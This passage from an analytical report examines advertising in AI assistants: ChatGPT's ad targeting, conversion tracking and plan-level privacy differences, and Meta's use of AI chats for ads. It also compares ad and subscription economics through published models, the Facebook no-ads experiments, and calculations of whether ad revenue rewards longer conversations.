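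Advertisers can also upload lists of their customers' email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to its users, according to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*. An advertiser can show ads only to people on the list, exclude them, or bid up to ten times as much to reach them. A shop's past customers may therefore see its ads in ChatGPT even if they have never mentioned the shop there.

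OpenAI limits what advertisers can learn from these lists. It requires at least 25,000 matched users before an advertiser can target a list or adjust its bids, does not reveal who matched, and usually deletes the uploaded file within 24 hours. These rules make it hard to single out one person. In its help page for users, OpenAI mentions advertisers' "targeting selections" but does not explain that these can include customer lists.

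A careful user who sees a mattress ad after asking about mattresses could infer the connection from the screen, but not the cookie, the hashed email address or the shop's report. Conversion tracking therefore fits the definition of a hidden cost better than the choice of ad does. How much harm it causes is a separate question. Online shops have long used similar tools with other advertising companies, so part of this data would circulate even if ChatGPT had no ads.

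### How Meta uses AI conversations

Meta has not disclosed any ads inside Meta AI, but since 16 December 2025 it has used people's interactions with its AI features to personalise the posts and ads they see elsewhere on its platforms. When it announced the change, Meta (2025) said that more than a billion people used Meta AI every month. Fortune (2025) called the change the company's first large-scale step towards making AI chats part of its core advertising business.

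Neowin's *Meta will soon start using your chats with its AI* gives the example of someone who talks to Meta AI about hiking and then sees hiking groups, posts and ads in Meta's other apps. The policy covers voice as well as text. According to Naidu, it also covers the AI's responses, the actions people request and the feedback they give.

Swipe Insight's *Meta Uses AI Interactions to Personalize Ads and Content Recommendations* (2025) reports that Meta combines data only across accounts a user has linked and has said it would not use sensitive topics for ads. Users can also adjust which ads they see through Meta's existing controls.

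ChatGPT users see an ad beside the conversation that prompted it. Someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking may see a hiking ad days later on Instagram, and nothing in the chat connects the two. Meta's design avoids interrupting the conversation, but makes it harder for users to notice that their data is being used. Microsoft's Copilot is closer to ChatGPT, and chooses its ads using the whole conversation in a session, according to Qiu and Mei.

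### Why conversations can reveal more than searches

A person considering a divorce might type "divorce lawyer cost" into a search engine, which shows an interest in divorce and perhaps concern about money. To get useful advice from an assistant, the same person might explain that they have been married for eleven years, that their spouse earns most of the income and does not know about the plan, and that they want to keep the house. The assistant may then ask about savings or children.

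The conversation reveals the person's dependence on their spouse, their secrecy and their priorities, none of which appears in the search. An advertiser could value those details because they show what the person needs and how urgently. OpenAI does not list divorce among its examples of topics where ads may not appear.

Qiu and Mei write that people use generative AI in open-ended, personal and sometimes sensitive settings, and rely on it for important decisions. An assistant's memory makes these conversations more revealing, because a detail from one can help explain another months later.

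The difference between assistants and search engines is one of degree. A search engine can also collect years of queries, and a search for a rare disease may reveal as much as a long chat. The divorce example shows what a conversation with an assistant can contain, but many conversations are about recipes or spreadsheets.

### Whether a paid plan protects its users

OpenAI's US privacy policy, dated 18 May 2026, applies to free users and individual subscribers. The company collects prompts, uploaded files, device details and usage records from both groups, and the main differences are in what it does with that data.

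| Use of personal data | Free and Go | Plus and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing ads in ChatGPT and measuring their results | Yes, with controls over personalisation | No |
| Training OpenAI's models | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Advertising OpenAI's own products on other sites | On by default in the two free accounts tested | Not on by default for the paying users tested |

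The last row comes from a *WIRED* investigation, as reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*. In an email dated 30 April, OpenAI had told users that it would share limited data, such as cookie identifiers and email addresses, with companies that help it advertise on platforms such as Instagram. It said it did not share chats. Two free accounts are too few to show what happens to all users, but the result is consistent with OpenAI's interest in persuading free users to subscribe. OpenAI gives the example of showing a free user an ad for Pro.

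Buying Plus or Pro therefore ends the uses of data that depend on showing ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI can still train on a subscriber's conversations unless the subscriber separately opts out, which free users can also do. Subscribers cannot always withdraw their data later. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, except for material that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account under its permission to train on chats. Subscribing also gives OpenAI the user's billing information.

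Go subscribers pay but remain within the advertising system, so the important boundary is not between free and paid plans. OpenAI's privacy policy does not cover content that OpenAI processes for business customers, including developers who build on its models. Separate contracts govern that content, so a business may negotiate protections that a Plus subscriber does not get.

Free users can get some of the same protection from ChatGPT's Temporary Chat mode. It shows no ads, and OpenAI does not use these conversations for training and normally deletes them within 30 days. But users give up the saved history that makes later conversations more convenient.

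At other companies, an absence of ads is even weaker evidence of privacy, as Meta AI shows. As Qiu and Mei describe it, Anthropic's commitment to keep Claude ad-free does not cover training. A person choosing an assistant for privacy therefore needs to check at least whether the company uses conversations for advertising and whether it trains on them. A subscription may change only one of these practices.

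This resembles what Han and colleagues found in Android apps, where paying tended to remove advertising companies but leave other data collection in place. But they recorded what apps sent over the network, while the comparison of ChatGPT's plans relies on OpenAI's own policies. Outsiders can observe some of the data that leaves a phone or browser, but not how OpenAI uses a conversation once it reaches the company's servers.

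### Whether ads make users withhold information

People who worry about how a company uses their conversations may share less. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, give the example of a business user who wants advice on improving a workflow but leaves out internal procedures for fear that the conversation will be used for advertising. The assistant then knows less about the problem and gives less useful advice. This would be a drawback of advertising even if the company never misused the data.

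Ji and colleagues include this loss in an economic model of an assistant funded by ads and subscriptions. They assume that advertising reduces usefulness more when the assistant is better, partly because a capable assistant can do more with detailed information. The assumption is plausible, but they did not measure how much people withhold.

A May 2026 survey by the market research company Zappi asked 1,000 American users of AI assistants about advertising. Zappi's summary, *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain*, reports that 27% said they would become less willing to use personalisation if assistants introduced advertising. Another 25% said they would keep memory on but opt out of ad targeting. Only the 27% clearly describe withholding information from the assistant. The 25% want it to remember them without using those memories to sell to them, which OpenAI's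 separate controls allow.

The survey also suggests that many people would tolerate ads. Among users of free assistants, 60% said they would continue with an ad-supported version, 17% would pay to avoid ads, and 17% would switch to another assistant. Of all respondents, 32% worried about privacy and data, and 33% feared that answers would become biased towards advertisers. When asked where ads would be most unacceptable, 17% chose work on confidential professional documents and 16% chose conversations about mental health.

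These answers are predictions, and people often fail to act on their privacy concerns. In research that Han and colleagues cite, 40% of participants said they would change their online behaviour if advertisers were collecting data about them. Zappi describes its results as a guide to the direction of opinion, not a precise forecast.

Kummer and Schulte found that free apps requesting a privacy-relevant permission with Google's "potentially malicious" warning had roughly 30% fewer installations than otherwise similar apps. Privacy-relevant permissions without the warning were not associated with fewer installations. The researchers caution that the permissions with warnings were probably more intrusive to begin with, so the figure overstates the warning's effect. Still, the pattern is consistent with people reacting to data collection when someone points it out.

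OpenAI could test directly whether ads make users withhold personal information. It introduced ads in different countries at different times, so it could compare how many people switched off memory, and how much personal detail they shared, before and after ads arrived. It could use countries still without ads to account for changes that had other causes. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

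## When paying with attention leaves users worse off than paying money

Users of an ad-supported assistant pay for it partly with their attention. They can mostly see this, unlike the battery charge and personal data that ads use, and those who dislike it can leave or buy an ad-free plan. Economists therefore treat ads as a kind of price and ask whether users would be better off paying money. Their models give conflicting results, and the best experiments come from Facebook rather than from assistants.

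### How many ads a company shows

An ad-supported service operates in a *two-sided market*, where it serves two groups of customers and each group cares about the size of the other. Advertisers want to reach as many users as possible, while users come for the service and usually want fewer ads.

The standard model is about commercial television and radio. Anderson and Coate (2005), in *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, write a viewer's benefit from a programme as

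benefit = β − γa − τλ.

Here β is the value of a programme that suits the viewer perfectly, a is the number of ads, and γ is the nuisance of each ad. The last term is the loss from a programme that does not quite match the viewer's taste, where λ is the size of the mismatch and τ is how much it matters. Viewers switch off if their benefit falls below zero.

The broadcaster's revenue per viewer is

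R(a) = p(a) × a,

where p(a) is what an advertiser pays to reach one viewer. This price falls as the number of ads rises, because the broadcaster has to sell the extra slots to advertisers who value them less. The broadcaster chooses the ad load that brings in the most revenue, and viewers' annoyance affects that choice only if it makes some of them leave.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each ad sells for p(a) = 10 − 0.1a cents when a user sees a ads per month, and that no user leaves. Revenue is then highest at 50 ads, which sell for 5 cents each and bring in $2.50 per user. The best number for users and advertisers combined is the one at which the last ad's value to its advertiser equals the annoyance it causes the user.

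| Nuisance cost per ad | Ads that maximise revenue | Ads that maximise the combined benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 50 | 80 |
| 5 cents | 50 | 50 |
| 8 cents | 50 | 20 |

The company can therefore show too many ads or too few. It may show too few because it limits ad space to keep the price up, which shuts out some advertisers who would pay more than the annoyance their ads would cause. Competition can reduce the number further, because two stations that are close substitutes each cut ads to attract the other's viewers. Anderson and Coate found that this can push advertising below the best level.

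"Too few" refers to the combined benefit. Viewers in the basic model always want fewer ads, because Anderson and Coate assume that sellers charge exactly what their products are worth to buyers, so viewers gain nothing from learning about a product.

### Comparing ads with a subscription

Suppose ten people use a service that shows each of them 50 ads a month, and each ad causes 8 cents of annoyance, or $4 a month per person. Four of them value the service at $5 a month, five at $12 and one at $60. If the company replaces the ads with a monthly fee, it earns the most by charging $12. Six people would pay that, bringing in $72, compared with $50 at a fee of $5 and $60 at a fee of $60.

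| Value of the service | People | Benefit to each with ads | Benefit to each with a $12 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 4 | $1 | $0 (does not subscribe) |
| $12 | 5 | $8 | $0 |
| $60 | 1 | $56 | $48 |
| Total for all ten | | $100 | $48 |

Every user is better off with ads than with a subscription, even though the company shows 50 ads and the combined benefit is highest at 20. People who would not pay for a subscription gain access, and the person who values the service most saves $12 and puts up with $4 of annoyance. The company prefers the subscription because it earns $72 from subscriptions and only $25 from ads.

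Anderson and Coate prove a more general version of this result. They define the "full price" as the subscription fee plus the annoyance from any remaining ads. If charging viewers does not increase the number of programmes, the full price rises whenever broadcasters choose to charge, leaving viewers worse off. The combined effect on viewers, advertisers and broadcasters can be positive or negative.

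A broadcaster that charges a fee may still show some ads. It adds them as long as each one brings in more than the fee cut needed to compensate viewers for the annoyance. In the example with 8 cents of annoyance, it shows ten ads a month. ChatGPT's Go plan also combines a fee with ads.

Subscriptions can benefit viewers by making additional programmes profitable. They are also the better system when an ad's annoyance to viewers outweighs its value to any advertiser, since the best number of ads is then zero. But Anderson and Coate's model assumes that all viewers dislike ads equally and correctly judge how much worse off ads make them. Changing either assumption can reverse which system is better.

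### When some users trust ads too much

In *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025) study a platform that mixes entertainment with ads for a product that suits some people and not others. A good impression from an ad is evidence that the product suits the viewer, but ads can also make an unsuitable product look good. "Sophisticated" users allow for this, while "naive" users underestimate how often it happens.

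Suppose a product suits 30 of every 100 people and is worth $50 to each of them. The ad makes a good impression on all 30 and on 28 of the other 70. Someone who gets a good impression therefore has about a 52% chance of liking the product and should pay at most $26. A naive user who thinks the ad is never wrong would pay $50.

That mistake makes naive users profitable to advertise to. Acemoglu and colleagues find that if the platform must choose between a free plan with ads and an ad-free subscription, it chooses ads when naive users' beliefs are far enough from the truth. It then shows so many ads that only naive users join. They end up worse off than if the platform did not exist, because they buy too much of the product.

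Sophisticated users also lose, even though they avoid the platform and see no ads, because naive users' extra demand allows the seller to raise the price that everyone pays. Letting the platform offer several plans makes matters worse, since it can then show ads to naive users while charging sophisticated users a fee.

Competition between platforms does not fully solve the problem, because naive users think the ads are useful and so have less reason to switch to a rival that shows fewer. If naive users learn from disappointing purchases, the harm shrinks but does not disappear.

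The model shows how ads could hurt people who never see them, but Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure how many users are naive or how much prices rise. It is also unclear how the result would apply to assistants. A user can ask an assistant to check an advertiser's claims, which could correct the mistake. But an ad beside trusted advice could seem more reliable than the same ad on a website.

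### Why ad-free subscribers can lose

Ji and colleagues adapt the economics of advertising to an AI assistant run by a monopoly. They do not treat the harm from ads as a fixed annoyance. Instead, ads reduce the share of the assistant's ability that users benefit from:

g = q(1 − δα).

The company supplies quality q, which costs more to provide as it rises. Ad intensity α runs from 0 to 1, and δ is the share of quality lost at full intensity. The effective quality g is what the user experiences after any loss from ads. Quality might be lost because a sponsor influences the advice, users trust it less, or they withhold information.

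If ads in the example with ten people make the assistant 25% less useful instead of causing $4 of annoyance, the person who values it at $60 loses $15. That person gets a benefit of $45 with ads and $48 with the $12 subscription, so the subscription is now better for them. The people who value the assistant at $5 and $12 still do better with ads.

A better assistant also earns more from each ad in this model, since it can understand more precisely what the user wants. Ad revenue per user is

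R = λqα + r̄(α − α²/2).

The first part grows with quality, and λ measures how strongly. The second part is ad revenue that doesn't depend on quality, and each additional ad adds less to it.

The company sets the quality, ad intensity and price of every plan, knowing that users will pick the plan that suits them best. Ji and colleagues plot one case with δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2 and r̄ = 0.15. For that case, their formulas give the following results, with users ranked by how much they value quality.

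| Users | What they get | Compared with a subscription-only assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | No useful service | No change |
| Next 42% | Useful service with full advertising | Better off |
| Next 18% | Some advertising and a fee | Worse off |
| Top 15% | No advertising | Worse off: same service, higher price |

With subscriptions alone, the lower half of users would get nothing useful. Advertising extends useful service to another quarter of the population, but total consumer surplus, the benefit users receive beyond what they pay, falls by about 17%. The person who values quality most pays about 5% more for an unchanged service.

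Ad-free subscribers lose because their alternatives get worse. In the example with ten people, the company charged everyone $12 to attract the people who valued the service at exactly that. Now suppose it sells those people a plan with ads for $9, all that the less useful version is worth to them. The person who values the full service at $60 could also buy that plan and get a net benefit of $36, so they are willing to pay up to $24 for the ad-free plan, twice what they paid before.

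The company earns $81.50 from this arrangement, including $12.50 from ads, compared with $72 from the subscription alone. The example exaggerates the increase in the ad-free price because it has only three kinds of user, but the mechanism is the same. Ji and colleagues also predict that if showing ads becomes more profitable, plans with some ads will get cheaper while ad-free plans get more expensive.

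Their second main finding is that a moderate limit on ads can be best for users, because it preserves some of the revenue that pays for better service. In another case, with δ = 0.9, consumer surplus was 0.049 with a moderate limit, 0.042 with a ban and 0.032 with no limit. Users in that case would be better off with a subscription-only assistant than with unrestricted advertising, and best off with limited advertising.

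The third finding is that as cheaper computing makes quality less expensive, the company improves its plans and shows fewer ads to people in the middle, since ads now spoil a more valuable service. Ad revenue can still rise if costs fall far enough, because each remaining ad appears beside a better answer and earns more.

Ji and colleagues assume the harm from ads rather than estimating it. Their comparison also requires a subscription-only assistant to be financially viable. If it could not cover its fixed costs, the alternative to advertising might be no assistant. Advertising lowers consumer surplus in some cases, but it always raises the total of consumer surplus and company profit in the part of the model they study.

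### When an ad costs the company more than it earns

A company that shows too many ads may lose users who would have brought in money later. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model this as a decision that the company makes each time a free user asks a question. It should show an ad only if

ad revenue × chance that the user reads the reply ≥ future revenue lost.

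The future revenue comes from later ads and from the chance that the user subscribes. Suppose an ad earns 5 cents if the user reads the reply, and 80% of users do, so the expected revenue is 4 cents. The company should show the ad if it would lose 3 cents of future revenue from the user by doing so, but not if it would lose 6.

This cutoff differs between users and questions. People who are easily put off by ads should see fewer of them, and questions that attract high-paying advertisers should carry more ads. An ad-free reply is especially worthwhile for someone close to subscribing, because one more good experience may persuade them to subscribe.

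In Zhang and colleagues' model, competition leads the company to show fewer ads. When other assistants improve, fewer people read a reply with an ad, so the ad earns less. Users also become harder to keep, which makes a good ad-free experience more valuable to the company. This result differs from that of Acemoglu and colleagues because Zhang and colleagues assume that seeing ads makes users more likely to leave.

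The researchers also simulated 500 users over 20 periods. Always showing ads brought in money early but lost users and potential subscribers. Switching to ad-free replies later did not recover what the company would have gained by offering them from the start. Never showing ads produced the most subscribers but gave up the most early revenue. The most profitable policy mixed ad-supported and ad-free replies.

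The simulations illustrate the model's assumptions and are not evidence about how real users behave. The model assumes that subscribers never cancel, which exaggerates the value of winning them. More importantly, the threat of losing users restrains a company only if users notice the harm. Someone who gets slightly worse advice because of a sponsor may never realise it and so have no reason to leave.

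### Facebook users who never saw ads

When people join Facebook, the company randomly assigns about 0.5% of them to never see ads in the newsfeed, the stream of posts on the main page. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used this experiment, which began in 2013, to test whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users.

In March and April 2022, researchers surveyed 53,083 people in 13 countries. Each person received a random offer of between $5 and $100 to stop using Facebook for a month. The researchers told participants they would honor some of the offers, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. They emailed 381 people, of whom 113 left Facebook for the month and received the money.

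| | With newsfeed ads | Without newsfeed ads |
|---|---|---|
| Median payment needed to give up Facebook for a month | $31.04 | $31.95 |
| Average time spent on Facebook | 9.4% lower | Baseline |

The 91-cent difference in value was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). With a sample of this size, the researchers had at least an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $3.18 or more. They conclude either that ads bother people very little or that benefits such as discovering products offset the annoyance.

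This is strong evidence that ads don't make a feed much less enjoyable. The study assigned users at random, lasted for years, and covered far more people than a university could normally recruit. The researchers found little sign that ads had biased the survey by driving the most annoyed people off Facebook beforehand. The median user in both groups had been a member for more than 11 years.

The experiment's 95% confidence interval for the effect of ads on users runs from a loss of $3.06 a month to a gain of $1.25. Facebook's average revenue per user worldwide was $3.18 a month at the time, so the experiment cannot rule out a loss to users almost as large as that revenue.

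The experiment also could not show what Facebook would be like without advertising. The people without ads used a product designed for an ad-funded business and bought from sellers whose prices reflected everyone else's exposure to ads. If naive customers pushed up those prices, as Acemoglu and colleagues suggest, both groups would have paid the higher prices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the limits of studying one user at a time. Four of the seven researchers work for Meta, Facebook's owner, and a fifth did during the research.

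### Hiding and replacing ads

An experiment run without Meta's help reached a similar conclusion. For *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American Facebook users to install a browser extension. After a six-week baseline period, the extension hid most ads for some users and, for others, replaced each ad with one that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. Each group had its own control group.

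Before the experiment, about one in eight items in the average person's feed was an ad. Hiding 82% of the ads increased time on Facebook by only 6%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis. This estimate implies that a 10% increase in ad load would reduce time on Facebook only slightly, by about 0.7%, or by 1.6% in an alternative calculation that reduces the influence of unusually heavy users.

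Replacing the ads with less relevant ones had little effect on Facebook use at first, but over 19 weeks people spent 13% less time on the site. People therefore seem to mind poorly chosen ads more than the presence of ads. This supports OpenAI's argument that relevant ads are better for users, although using the personal data needed to choose them has its own drawbacks.

Neither change had a significant effect on how much people wanted to be paid to give up Facebook. This agrees with the finding of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, but the sample was much smaller and the estimates were less precise.

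The researchers also found that Facebook showed some people many more ads than others, and that these differences persisted. Ads took up a smaller share of the feed, by nearly two percentage points, for users the researchers predicted to be more sensitive to them. A company can thus show more ads to people who are likely to tolerate them, much as a shop might charge more to customers who are unlikely to leave.

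### Simulations that favour ad funding

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used their results to simulate a version of Facebook funded only by subscriptions. Profits were about the same as with ads, but users spent less time on the site and consumer surplus was lower. When the simulated users could choose between ads and a paid ad-free version, about 17% paid. That matches the share of free assistant users who told Zappi they would pay to avoid ads, although the two figures come from very different methods.

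Subscriptions did badly because people reacted much more strongly to a fee than to ads, and because Facebook became less valuable to everyone when some users left. The researchers conclude that advertising is a relatively efficient way to pay for social media. Their result is the opposite of Acemoglu and colleagues', and it is based on measured behaviour as well as theory.

However, the simulated response to a fee depends heavily on an assumption about how much people would pay for Facebook. The experiment measured what people would accept to give it up, which is often very different from what they would pay to use it. The researchers multiplied the first amount by 0.05 to estimate the second, based on an earlier study by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They therefore assumed that someone who wants $31 to give up Facebook for a month would pay only $1.55 for it. If people would pay more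 than this, subscriptions exclude fewer of them and look better.

The simulations also hold the quality of Facebook's content constant, so they leave out the complaint that advertising leads companies to build more addictive products. The experiment covered only desktop computers, but the Facebook study included phones and found a similarly small response to ads.

### What OpenAI has reported

The closest evidence about an assistant comes from OpenAI, which reported on 26 March 2026 that ads had not affected trust and that users rarely dismissed them. It also said its ads were becoming more relevant, and treated these results as grounds for expanding the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

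Without the figures, nobody outside the company can tell how large an effect the test could have missed. The test had been running for only 45 days, and fewer than 20% of eligible Americans saw an ad on any given day. If trust fell by five points among people who saw an ad that day and stayed the same among everyone else, the average across all users would fall by less than one point. The delayed response to irrelevant ads on Facebook also suggests that six weeks may be too short to see how people adjust.

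OpenAI's report is consistent with both Facebook studies and gives some reason to doubt that labelled ads quickly drive users away. But trust is an especially ambiguous measure for an assistant, because if ads made the answers worse without users noticing, trust would stay the same even though users were worse off.

### Which assumptions fit an adviser

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what users lose when they see an ad. On a feed, an ad replaces one post among many, and a person can scroll past it in a second. A fixed nuisance cost describes this loss well. It also describes the loss from a labelled box below a ChatGPT answer, provided the ad doesn't change the answer.

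If sponsors influence the answer, or users hold back information, the loss depends on what is at stake. A biased suggestion does little harm to someone planning a potluck dinner, but someone choosing a mortgage could lose thousands of dollars, which far outweighs years of annoyance from ads. For such decisions, the proportional loss that Ji and colleagues assume is more realistic than a fixed loss per ad. OpenAI's claim that ads don't influence answers is therefore central to the economics as well as to trust.

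The Facebook simulations probably make subscriptions look worse than they would be for an assistant. Social media loses much of its value when a person's friends leave, but an assistant can answer a question just as well if none of that person's friends use it. Charging for an assistant would still exclude people, but it would harm the remaining users less than charging for Facebook would. Many people also pay for ChatGPT Plus, whereas Facebook has little history of charging its users.

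The cost of computing strengthens the case for ads. In Anderson and Coate's model, a programme costs the same to make however many people watch it. An assistant's costs rise with use, so a provider without ads has a reason to give free users a weaker model or a lower message limit. For people who cannot afford a subscription, it is fair to compare an ad-funded assistant with that reduced service rather than with Plus.

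Estimates of what a service is worth to its users are also reliable only if those users know what they are getting. Facebook users can tell whether they enjoyed their feed, so the payment they want for giving it up is a reasonable measure of its value. But people often consult an adviser because they cannot judge the answer themselves. Someone who bought a worse insurance policy on an assistant's recommendation might value the assistant as highly as before, and the method researchers used to find almost no harm from ads on Facebook would miss the loss.

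## Whether advertising revenue rewards longer use

Whether longer conversations are profitable for the provider of an ad-supported assistant depends on ad prices and computing costs, which changed a great deal during 2026. The provider earns money only when people use the assistant, which seems to reward longer use, but each reply costs money to compute, and advertisers often pay for clicks or sales instead of views. Even if longer use were clearly profitable, that would not prove that a company tries to encourage it.

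### How advertisers pay

Online advertisers usually pay in one of three ways. With *cost per mille* (CPM), they pay for every thousand times an ad appears. With *cost per click* (CPC), they pay only when someone clicks. With *cost per action* (CPA), they pay when someone does what the advertiser wanted, such as buying a product.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is hiring ad-tech firms to make ChatGPT ads talk back* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's ads launched at roughly $60 per thousand views. The AI Ad Economy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* (2026) reports that in May OpenAI let advertisers bid by the click and gave them tools to track conversions. By the end of August, OpenAI said that most campaigns used either cost-per-click or "outcome-optimized" bidding. "Outcome-optimized" suggests that the system looks for people likely to buy or sign up, but it does not necessarily mean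 that advertisers pay only for sales.

Osmundson's *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (2026) found that click prices ranged from $3 to $22, and OpenAI had published no benchmarks to explain the variation.

Qiu and Mei describe ChatGPT's auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In the usual auction of this kind, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose a luggage shop bids $2.50 per click and scores 0.9 for relevance, while a bank bids $4 and scores 0.5. The shop wins, 2.25 to 2.00, and pays $2.22 per click. OpenAI's revenue from an ad therefore depends on how many advertisers want to reach people having that conversation, and on how relevant their ads are.

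In November, OpenAI gave its own software more control over advertisers' bids. Schwartz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT Ads Bidding Options* that the company had emailed advertisers about changes starting on 9 November. Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Ads Is Replacing Max Bid & Max CPC With Cost Targets* that it was replacing two manual bid limits with average cost targets. An advertiser with a $5 limit never pays more than $5 for a click, whereas a $5 average target lets the system spend, for example, $9 on a promising click and balance it with cheaper ones.

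### What each form of payment rewards

Suppose one person sends 30 messages about a television series and sees two ads, while another sends four messages about buying a suitcase and sees one. Harvey (2026) estimates in *ChatGPT's Free Ride Is Over* that answering a question costs about a third of a cent. At that rate, the first conversation costs about 10 cents to compute and the second about 1.3 cents.

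The other assumptions are invented. They are that 0.1% of television ads lead to a click, compared with 3% of suitcase ads, and that 1% of people who click a television ad buy something, compared with 10% of those who click a suitcase ad.

| Advertiser pays | Profit from the television chat | Profit from the suitcase chat |
|---|---|---|
| $60 per thousand views | 2.0 cents | 4.7 cents |
| $3 per click | −9.4 cents | 7.7 cents |
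| $30 per sale | −9.9 cents | 7.7 cents |

If the television fan sent another 30 messages and saw two more ads, OpenAI would earn 2 more cents when advertisers pay per view, but lose another 9.4 cents when they pay per click.

The familiar complaint that advertising rewards a company for holding people's attention best fits payment per view. When advertisers pay per click or per sale, the subject of a conversation matters much more than its length, and a click may end the session by taking the user to another site. These payments also give the provider more reason to steer a conversation towards something a person can buy. OpenAI's move from charging for views to charging for clicks and outcomes has therefore probably given it less incentive to prolong conversations and more to steer them towards products.

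### The value of one more message

The provider's gain from one more message is

gain = chance of an ad × revenue per ad − cost of computing the reply.

The best public figure for the chance of an ad comes from a test in which the magazine *WIRED* asked ChatGPT 500 questions. Ads followed about 20% of the questions in new conversations, according to a summary in LLMBase's *ChatGPT Ads Analysis* (2026). At the launch price of 6 cents per ad and Harvey's computing cost of 0.33 cents per question, the gain per question is 0.20 × 6 − 0.33 = 0.87 cents.

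Harvey's figure of a third of a cent per question is uncertain. He multiplies it by a trillion questions a year and describes the result, about $3 billion, as the cost of electricity alone. But at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a third of a cent buys about 33 watt-hours, which is implausibly high for an ordinary text reply. The figure makes more sense as an estimate of the total computing cost.

The 20% figure probably overstates how often ads appear. Travel questions drew the most ads in *WIRED*'s test, and someone asking for help with homework or a spreadsheet may see far fewer.

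OpenAI appears to lose money on each message from an average free user. Maximilian Kaiser of the Vienna University of Economics and Business and Christian Schulze of the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management estimate that a free user brings in about $1 a year in ad revenue and costs about $5 in computing. Rijo (2026) reports on their October 2026 working paper in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*.

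If each reply costs a third of a cent, $5 pays for 1,500 messages a year, or about four a day. At 6 cents per ad, $1 of ad revenue represents about 17 ads a year, or one for roughly every 90 messages. The provider then loses about 0.27 cents on the average message, and would still lose about 0.2 cents if ad revenue per user had doubled since the estimate.

The next table uses the launch price of 6 cents per view. The two lower computing costs are assumptions that show what happens as computing gets cheaper.

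| Cost of computing a reply | Ad after 1% of messages | Ad after 5% | Ad after 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 cents | −0.27 cents | −0.03 cents | 0.87 cents |
| 0.10 cents | −0.04 cents | 0.20 cents | 1.10 cents |
| 0.03 cents | 0.03 cents | 0.27 cents | 1.17 cents |

At the current estimated cost, an extra message loses money unless ads follow at least 5.6% of messages. If computing became ten times cheaper, an extra message would be profitable even if ads followed only 1% of messages. Falling computing costs therefore strengthen the incentive to extend use, even if ads become no more common or expensive. More demanding replies weaken that incentive. If a long piece of reasoning costs 5 cents to compute, a 20% chance of a 6-cent ad brings in only 1.2 cents on average.

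When advertisers pay by the click, the average revenue per ad is the price of a click multiplied by the chance that someone clicks. The highest-spending ChatGPT advertiser with publicly known figures paid $1.72 per click, according to Rijo. Assuming one ad in 100 gets a click, each ad earns 1.72 cents on average. With ads after 20% of messages, the average revenue per message is 0.34 cents, almost exactly the cost of computing a reply.

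Kaiser and Schulze doubt that advertisers will keep paying that much. Using sales data from online shops, they found that a visit from a paid ChatGPT ad in the United States brought in $0.89, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a paid Google search ad. They calculate that a ChatGPT click is worth only about $0.26 if advertisers expect the same return as from Google. At that price, and with the same click rate, the cost of computing would have to fall to less than a sixth of its current level before an extra message covered its own cost. OpenAI cites an online retailer whose sales were three times its ad spending over 28 days, but a company promoting its own ads has an incentive to choose a successful example.

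The calculation also assumes that an extra message earns as much as the average one, but it earns nothing if no advertiser wants the space. According to The Information, OpenAI made its deals with two advertising technology firms to fill unused ad space, so ChatGPT probably had more space than its advertisers wanted to buy. If advertisers have fixed budgets, more messages may lower the price of each ad without raising total revenue.

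But an extra message can make the next ad more valuable. Osmundson describes OpenAI's system as using several turns to interpret what a user wants. Someone who asks about Portugal, then family hotels, then the first week of August is worth more to a hotel after the third message than after the first. This gives the provider a reason to keep a shopping conversation going, at least until the person's needs are clear.

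OpenAI's revenue plans add to the pressure. Kaiser and Schulze calculate that the company's projections for 2030 imply about $40 of ad revenue per free user each year. At the launch price, each user would have to see about 670 ads a year, or almost two a day. At $0.26 per click and one click per 100 ads, each user would have to see about 42 a day. Since the average user sends about four messages a day by the estimate above, OpenAI could not plausibly show that many ads through longer use alone. It would need to earn much more per ad, which makes steering at least as important a concern as engagement.

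### What subscriptions and usage fees reward

A company with a flat subscription earns nothing extra when someone sends more messages, but it can still benefit from regular use if that makes people less likely to cancel.

Suppose a Plus subscriber pays $20 a month, sends 300 messages a month that cost $1 in total to compute, and has a 6% chance of cancelling each month. The average subscriber then stays for about 17 months and brings in $317 after computing costs. Now suppose sending 600 messages a month would lower the chance of cancelling to 5%. The monthly profit would fall from $19 to $18, but the average subscriber would stay for 20 months and bring in $360. The company would break even on the extra messages if they reduced the monthly cancellation rate to just under 5.7%.

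These cancellation rates are invented, but the example shows how a subscription can reward a company for more use even though each message costs it money. The company benefits from anything that makes people renew, whether that is good advice, emotional attachment or a habit they would rather not have. Long sessions have no special value to the company, and a subscriber who gets what they need in one short visit a week costs less to serve than one who chats every evening.

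Free users also matter to a subscription business, because some later subscribe. If a new subscriber is worth $317, a message that raises a free user's chance of subscribing by one in 100,000 is worth about 0.32 cents, nearly enough to cover its computing cost. A provider with no ads could therefore have a reason to keep free users coming back.

Usage fees reward longer use most directly. Developers and businesses usually pay according to how much text a model reads and writes. If a provider charges 1 cent for a reply that costs it a third of a cent, it earns two-thirds of a cent on every such reply, and more on longer ones. The main restraint is the customer's bill, which grows with use. A business that thinks an assistant is too wordy can see what the extra words cost and switch to another provider.

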